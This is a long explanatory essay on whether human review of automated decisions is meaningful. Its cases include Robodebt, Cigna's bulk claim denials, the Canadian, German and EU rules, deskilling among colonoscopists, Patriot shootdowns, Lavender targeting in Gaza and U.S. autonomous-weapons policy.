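
Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the official was following the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. He compared the letter to one that a typist gets wrong and the official who dictated it signs without checking. He also warned that the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static" when computers increasingly make decisions without human thought. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases would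 be rare. Kerr doubted that, and Huggins agrees with him. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

In this case, requiring a human mental process protected the agency from being held to its own letter, although the requirement sounds like a protection for citizens. The same reasoning could help someone who receives an automated demand that no official has considered, but that person would need to know what happened inside the agency, whereas the tax office could call its own official as a witness. Kerr's test is fairer to people who rely on official letters, but neither it nor a deeming provision stops an agency from automating decisions that need judgement. A deeming provision makes a program's output legally effective but doesn't enable the program to decide what is "fair and reasonable".

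### The German and Canadian limits

Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if another law permits it and the official has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Tax offices can therefore issue routine assessments automatically. A taxpayer who thinks the case is unusual can write an explanation in a dedicated field on the return, and an official must then deal with it. This gives the taxpayer a practical way to say something new, as *British Oxygen* requires.

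The German test is easier to apply than one based on how much a score influenced somebody, but decisions that involve no discretion can still require judgement. Whether a claimant can lift ten kilograms is a question of fact, and officials can easily get it wrong. The limit also applies only to full automation, so an official's quick approval is enough to avoid it.

Canada looks at the consequences instead. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, covers systems that support officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that places it at one of four levels:

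| Level | Expected effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no effect, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

The directive sensibly ties the requirement for a person to the harm an error could do, but each department scores its own systems. Reporting enough safeguards, such as consultations and data checks, cuts a system's risk score by 15%. A system at 55%, just inside level III, can therefore drop to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The directive is also government policy, not a statute, which makes it harder for people outside government to enforce.

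Canadian immigration officials have divided the work in a way that avoids part of the problem. For some visitor visas, software can approve the eligibility part of a routine application but can't refuse anyone. An officer examines everything else and still decides whether to admit the person. Some applicants may wait longer because of how the software sorts the files, and officers might come to treat the files it doesn't approve as suspicious.

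### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency automates a finding of fact that it has no evidence for. People on benefits told the agency, Centrelink, what they earned each fortnight, because their entitlement depended on it. Employers gave the tax office figures for a longer period, often a whole year. Centrelink staff investigated about 20,000 cases a year in which the two sets of records disagreed, and could ask the recipient or the employer for payslips.

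From 2015 the government set out to recover far more money. Centrelink divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in each one. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and spends six months on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She earns nothing while receiving it and reports this correctly. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, which would reduce her benefit by A$450 a fortnight. The system calculates an overpayment of that amount for each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit, and she gets a bill for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

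In 2016 Centrelink automated the process and removed most of the staff checks. At its height the system started about 20,000 cases a week, as many as staff had once handled in a year. Letters told people to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes more than five years old, the system used the average. Centrelink often added a 10% recovery fee. It also took money from tax refunds and hired private debt collectors. Two mothers later gave evidence that their sons had killed themselves after being pursued for debts.

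Government lawyers warned as early as 2014 that averaging in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. In 2017 a Senate committee found a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness" (quoted in Huggins) at every stage. Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals also ruled that an average could not prove a debt. Their decisions were unpublished and Centrelink didn't appeal against them, so it could cancel one person's debt and keep pursuing everyone else's.

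The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. In 2021 the same court approved a class action settlement. The court recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

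Putting an official back at the end of the process would not have made the debts lawful. Staff handled the cases themselves during the scheme's first year and still used averages. The earlier checks had been valuable because they produced evidence about the relevant fortnights, but the new scheme left recipients to find that evidence or pay. A rule like Germany's would not have helped much either if it covered only decisions involving discretion, since whether someone has been overpaid depends on facts and arithmetic.

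The commission recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations, a clear route to review, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor such systems. The government accepted these proposals at least in principle and began consulting on a framework in November 2024. It has also revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body whose 2004 guidance on automation long predated Robodebt. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with substantial help from software. These statements are useful to researchers and journalists, but they are too general to have told people that an average was the only basis for their debt.

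### The UK Joint Committee's report

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing law leaves people unable to challenge decisions because they often don't know that AI was involved. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, adds that merely having a human in the loop doesn't amount to meaningful involvement, and calls for stronger and clearer rules on automated decisions.

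*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) says the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and time to act on that view. To meet the committee's standard, an authority would probably need to have officers record a view before they see the output, at least in a sample of cases.

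The committee's proposals on suppliers could help officials as much as its comments on reviewers. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations, including a dedicated AI Bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and a duty of due diligence on everyone in the supply chain. The committee found that developers can now pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify the risks. A council can't make proper inquiries under *Tameside* if its supplier won't say how it tested the software, and a duty on the supplier would make it harder to refuse. The extra cost could deter small suppliers, though the committee wants lighter rules for low-risk systems.

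Ministers had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

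## What skill, time and staff does real review take?

An authority that wants officers to form their own view of each case has to employ enough of them. Suppose the housing agency has four reviewers, each with six working hours a day, and its software produces 600 recommendations a day. The reviewers have 1,440 minutes between them, or 2.4 minutes per file. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can review 120 files a day, a fifth of the total.

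Reviewing every file would take 20 people working each day, plus extra staff to cover holidays and illness. Letting files wait wouldn't help, because the backlog would grow by 480 files a day and reach 80 days' work after 20 working days.

The agency could instead send reviewers fewer files. If the software recommends granting 480 claims a day and refusing 120, the four reviewers can examine every proposed refusal while the grants are approved automatically. Canada's visa software has a similar limit: it can approve applications but not refuse them. Nobody would then check for wrongful payments, however, and the reviewers could not keep up if refusals rose much above 120 a day.

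Reviewing a random fifth of the files takes the same staff, but it is better suited to measuring the software's error rate than to correcting individual decisions. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a day's files contain about 30 errors, of which about six fall in the sample. Even flawless reviewers would leave the other 24 claimants with a wrong decision. But from a month's sample of 2,400 files, managers could estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point and tell whether the software needed fixing.

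The agency could also have officers sign all 600 files in a fifth of the time that proper review takes, which would cost the same four salaries as sampling. Sampling is more honest and more useful, but if the law restricts decisions that no person has reviewed, an agency has a reason to prefer having every file signed.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In many American states, a health insurer must have a doctor review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how the insurer Cigna handled this for certain tests and procedures. Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one that Cigna accepted as justifying the procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of the company's medical directors. Former employees said that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

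Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been difficult to document one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in van Terheyden's favour seven months after the test.

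Cigna replied that the process covers only about 50 cheap tests and procedures, and pays 94% of the claims automatically. It said the process takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. The company also said that the software only matches codes, without using AI, and that medical directors do review the mismatches.

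Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's account. If the 94% figure held in those two months, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims, but a high payment rate doesn't show that anyone examined the denials. Cigna's comparison with Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, is more persuasive. Medicare also rejects claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code, and checking a code takes no medical skill. But according to ProPublica, Medicare's automatic check doesn't reject claims on medical grounds, whereas the letter van Terheyden received gave a medical reason and was signed by a doctor. Cigna's reply includes no figure for how long its doctors spend on a claim.

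Two Cigna members in California filed a class action in July 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm* quotes Cigna as saying it could not confirm that the process had affected them. Becker's *Lawsuits pile up against Cigna over alleged mass claim denials* reports further suits, including one by a shareholder. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna that its high rate of successful appeals suggested patients were paying for care it should have covered. That rate probably overstates the share of denials that were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

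In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the California case but let the rest proceed, partly because the members' plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. A month earlier, a judge in Minnesota had allowed contract claims against another insurer, UnitedHealth, over software that predicts how long patients will need nursing care. UnitedHealth's plan documents also described decisions as made by doctors and clinical staff. UnitedHealth denies that the software decides coverage, and neither ruling settled whether an insurer had broken its promises.

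Several states have since passed laws that reserve such denials for clinicians. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent professional may do so, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Texas and Maryland adopted their own restrictions in 2025. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Neither California nor Arizona sets a minimum time per claim, so although a regulator could easily show that nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, it would have a harder case against an insurer whose doctors took two minutes.

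### Four conditions for effective oversight

Reviewers need more than time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if they meet four conditions. The examples in the last column apply these conditions to the housing agency.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How an officer could lack it |
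|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | The payment software ignores her override |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the system and her own options | She has 2.4 minutes and can't see what raised the score |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | She can't concentrate after 100 nearly identical files |
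| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk while respecting other interests | Her bonus depends on how many files she clears |

On their account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An agency that gives an officer too little time to understand a file can't fairly blame her for approving it. People seem to feel this too. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with a drone crash than participants who had a choice.

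A single feature of a reviewer's job can affect several conditions for good review, sometimes in opposite directions. Officers who have to account for their decisions may read files more carefully, but they may also override less often if only overrides require a report. Combining roles can also give a reviewer conflicting goals. A hiring manager who is supposed to correct unfair rankings may have to interview candidates who look weaker on paper, while her boss judges her on finding the strongest ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that stimulating work and some autonomy should help reviewers stay attentive, which is a reason not to give anyone a full day of routine confirmations.

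Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough for a particular job. An agency needs that figure to decide how many reviewers to hire. It could estimate the figure by giving officers test files with known errors and counting how many errors they catch, and how many correct results they wrongly change, in 3, 6 and 12 minutes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

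The EU's AI Act imposes oversight duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. It divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

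- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Requiring people to be aware of automation bias is weaker than requiring them to resist it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

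The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article sets a staffing level or a minimum time per case. "Support" could be read to include time, but Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The agency with four reviewers could train them well, give them full authority and still leave them 2.4 minutes per file. Colorado's rules are more specific because they count the reviewer's time and expertise as evidence of an independent review.

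Providers could partly fill this gap by stating how long a proper review takes in the instructions for use, which deployers must follow. But a company that sells software by promising to save labour has little incentive to include that figure.

Sterz and colleagues find the requirements listed in Article 14 uneven. A stop button is concrete, while understanding a system's limitations could mean almost anything. The list also omits any need to understand the system's inputs, and the Act barely addresses the reviewer's motives. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover requirements like those in Article 14. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but can't tell from a training certificate whether a reviewer is still reading the files by the afternoon.

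None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems introduced before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so an employer that installs existing hiring software in November 2027 may never owe these duties for it. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a general duty on organisations to ensure that staff understand AI, and they must now take measures to support that understanding.

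### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Training a reviewer once may not be enough if the work no longer exercises the skill. Bainbridge predicted this in 1983, and researchers have begun to measure it in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight suspicious growths. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which having the AI on raised the share found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

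A Polish study published in 2025 compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some afterwards. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. If the cause was a loss of skill, patients would be worse off whenever the AI was unavailable, and doctors would be less able to notice what it had missed.

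But the study only compared two periods, and the patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between them. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal from a single study that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

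| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. They found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods, so the doctors had neither lost nor gained skill.

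This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not show whether doctors had stopped noticing them, and small growths accounted for much of the AI's benefit in the randomised trial. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone.

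Nobody in these studies reviewed benefit claims, where skills might fade faster or more slowly. An agency can protect against the risk with a fairly small loss of output. If each of its four reviewers decided five claims a day from scratch, without seeing the software's recommendation, at 18 minutes each, that would take 90 minutes and leave each reviewer time for about 22 reviews. Together they would handle 110 files a day instead of 120. The 20 unaided decisions would also show how often reviewers disagree with the software when it can't influence them.

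### What shapes a loan officer's choices

Skilled reviewers with enough time still work for an employer with its own aims. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) studied German consumer lending through a roundtable and 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' software applies fixed rules to an applicant's finances and shows the front-desk adviser a traffic light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means rejection. Yellow means the software has reached no clear result, so a risk analyst examines the application and can decide largely independently.

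The yellow light is a form of deferral, so it works only when the software detects that a case is uncertain. One interviewee described a couple who wanted a loan shortly before the husband retired. He had accepted a severance payment that would easily last the ten months until his pension began. The software recorded only that he had no income, which leads to a negative result, so someone at the bank had to notice the problem and overrule the result. Another interviewee recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave, which staff processed entirely by hand because the standard system couldn't handle their situation.

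Advisers and analysts have the authority to make such exceptions, and Züger and colleagues identify several things that affect whether they do. A bank that bases bonuses on the volume of loans encourages more risk than one that rewards accurate forecasts. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single mistake may hesitate to depart from the recommendation. It also matters whether colleagues can criticise the system openly.

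Even some people who worked with the software every day called it AI and overestimated its abilities, although managers explained that it only followed rules. Someone who thinks the software has weighed an applicant's whole situation has less reason to check whether it left out a severance payment.

Experience could help or harm a review. Interviewees valued analysts who knew immediately where to look, but one interviewee described colleagues who turned down a financially sound business customer because an earlier borrower in the same industry had defaulted.

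The study shows how these influences work but not how strong they are, since the researchers didn't count overrides or compare the decisions with later defaults. Several bank employees also stressed that people make the decisions, but they have reasons to say so. Their accounts of exceptions are more informative because they describe particular facts that the software couldn't record.

### Who pays for review

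The deployer pays the reviewers, while much of the benefit goes to the people whose cases they correct. Suppose the housing officers took 18 minutes to decide a claim before the agency had software. The 600 daily claims would have kept 30 officers busy.

| Arrangement | Officers needed | Salaries saved |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decide every claim without software | 30 | 0 |
| Officers review every recommendation for 12 minutes | 20 | 10 |
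| Officers review a fifth of the recommendations | 4 | 26 |
| Officers sign every recommendation in 2.4 minutes | 4 | 26 |

Properly reviewing every file would use up 16 of the 26 salaries the agency could otherwise save. A supplier who promises to save all 26 is assuming that nobody will properly review most of the files.

Cigna's figures show the same pressure. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to its list for bulk denials, and it went on to add it. According to a company presentation that ProPublica obtained, the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $300 each, ordinary review of the extra denials would have cost $5.3 million, more than twice the saving. Reviewing only the 5% that patients were expected to appeal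 would have cost about $270,000.

This saving depends on patients doing some of the work. Van Terheyden had to pursue his appeal for months to recover $350, and most people would give up sooner. Cigna says that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that doctors in its network shouldn't bill patients for these denials. If so, the doctor's practice often bears the cost of a wrong denial instead, because it has to resubmit the claim or go unpaid.

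It is reasonable to object to spending $300 to review a $350 claim, because everyone who pays premiums bears the expense. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would be inefficient and would mean hiring many more medical directors. But an insurer in that position has options that don't require a doctor to sign a judgement no doctor has made. It can pay the claim, as Cigna had done with the nerve test, or it can openly reject incorrectly coded claims as a clerical matter and make them easy to correct.

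*Humans in the Lead*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), says that many councils, too, are considering automated decisions to reduce costs, and urges them to provide competent, timely and meaningful review. A council that treats all of its officers' time as a cost to remove will struggle to both save money and provide that review.

Restoring human review after cutting experienced staff can be expensive. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that companies dismissed such staff to fund AI and now hire some of them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. Her article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how common this is. She also cites a report that OpenAI dismissed several contractors for using AI to grade its models' answers, a job they were hired to do themselves. An employer can pay for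 human review and still not get it if the workload tempts reviewers to take shortcuts.

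## Who decides in a military strike when software proposes the target?

Unlike an insurer's 1.2-second denials, which patients could appeal, an air strike cannot be reversed. The law of armed conflict therefore requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to carry out checks beforehand.

### What the law asks of an attacker

The fullest statement of the rules is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel never joined it, but both accept its central rules as customary law, which binds every state.

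Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, and at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Attackers must hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Their precautions must include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

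These rules don't mention software or require a person to fire the weapon. But "excessive" has no agreed number. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but somebody still has to judge how many deaths would be too many for a given target.

When Britain joined the protocol, it said that "feasible" means what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. Whether an attack is lawful therefore depends partly on the information, staff and time available.

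A crew with a missile one minute away can't verify much, and the law doesn't expect it to. A headquarters planning to bomb a house later in the week usually has time to check the target again. Suppose it has 100 proposed targets and enough analysts to verify 30. The commander may argue that the other 70 will escape or keep firing rockets if he waits, and that is a relevant consideration. It is less clear how far he can rely on a shortage of analysts that he could have avoided. The committee's reasoning suggests that he can't rely on it very far.

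### Weapons that select targets and software that lists them

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the particular target or group of targets, although software may find and rank the candidates and time the shot. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, but selecting only a model of tank is not specific enough.

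A decision-support system combines material such as phone records and drone video and lists people or buildings for someone to approve as targets. It does not fire weapons. After approval, other people may plan and carry out the attack.

| System | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Proposes a target | Approves it before anyone plans a strike |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Tracks and ranks possible targets | Selects the target |
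| Supervised autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks | Can stop it |
| Unsupervised autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks | Decides where and when to activate it |

The person is in the loop in the first two rows and on the loop in the third. As with the one-click benefits office, a person in the loop may have little influence over the outcome.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer tracks and classifies whatever its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. This mode is meant mainly for ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond.

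On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the computer had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, because its criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad. The battery received no valid identification signal from the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked the wider picture of air traffic.

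The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board considered them fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as the aircraft changed course.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, crews had orders to keep their launchers on standby so that Patriot couldn't fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared, an order came to make the launchers ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

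The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,500 for every missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low misclassification rate could lead to a shootdown. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

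Trusting the device makes sense for collision warnings between airliners because both aircraft receive coordinated instructions, but a friendly pilot can't coordinate with a battery that has classified his aircraft as a missile. A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did decide to fire. The crew needed the air picture and practice at questioning the computer's classifications.

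### Approval in 20 seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham on software called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that Lavender rated people there by how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects.

According to the sources, the army approved the lists for broad use after a check of a sample of several hundred marked people found that 90% were linked to Hamas. Officers didn't have to examine the underlying data or find out why the software chose someone. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day, mainly checking that the target was a man. He described his contribution as a "stamp of approval". The sources also said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or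 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked, often at home.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. It also said it assesses military advantage and expected civilian harm individually for each strike.

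At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Because the sample came from people Lavender had already marked, the 10% error rate implies about 3,700 wrongly marked people. Checking for a man's voice would catch cases where a phone now belonged to a woman, but would miss every man the software had wrongly marked. The reporting doesn't establish how many of the 37,000 the army approved or attacked.

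The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The military's statement is mostly about what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. A database that cross-references records can also produce a rating, whatever the army calls it. But the testimony of six anonymous officers can't show how common the practice was, and other units may have checked more carefully. Records of how long analysts spent on each file, and how many they rejected, would be much better evidence. Twenty seconds isn't enough to verify a name that only software has examined, though it might be enough to confirm a file that a colleague had already researched.

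There is better evidence that software greatly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. Unless the number of analysts grows at a similar rate, they have less time for each target, which encourages automation bias even among careful people. If commanders also set the acceptable number of civilian deaths in advance for a whole class of targets, as the officers alleged, nobody weighs each attack individually.

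### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them. The department doesn't say how much judgment is appropriate, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander who decides where and when to activate an autonomous weapon may already have exercised enough judgment to comply.

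Some of the directive's other requirements address failures like those of 2003. Operators must be trained in the system's limits, and displays must show clearly what the system will do and what the operators must do. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask for further input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks by machines or missiles. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify as such a system. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

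The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, so it probably excludes software that only produces a list of targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. That would close an important gap, because the list can determine who is attacked long before anyone selects a missile.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It calls for faster adoption of AI but keeps commanders responsible for its use. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition with a person on the loop who doesn't approve anything.

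Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary a week later that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked what would protect American troops from mistaken targeting recommendations as well as from autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the existing reviews, so outsiders can't easily judge how well they work.

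Congress could write the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a June 2026 draft of a defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make commanders ultimately responsible for the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill also covers AI used to plan attacks, so it would apply to decision-support systems. But the bill doesn't define human judgement either, so an officer with 20 seconds to review each target might formally comply.

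### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the defence department wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its contractual limit on fully autonomous weapons or to allow mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day be needed. The department held that a company shouldn't dictate military decisions.

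The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. The June presidential memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or significantly change a military AI system without the government's approval.

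The department has a good argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should set the rules for using force. A supplier that could switch off a system during a battle would hold a veto that nobody voted for. But "any lawful use" doesn't guarantee much human authority, because American law doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite its own directive. Anthropic also knows more than its customer about where its models fail, which is a reason to listen to its warnings even if it shouldn't have the final say.

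The company's limit would leave much of the problem unaddressed. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Under the directive's definition, a model that proposes targets for hurried approval isn't an autonomous weapon.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 popularised from 2013. Control suggests a continuing ability to affect what a weapon does, whereas a commander can exercise judgement just once, before activating it. Both phrases are vague. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has backed its call for human control with more specific proposals to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably,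 and to limit what the others can target and where and for how long they can be used.

States have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

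The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Even a strong treaty might not cover software like Lavender, because the talks concern weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

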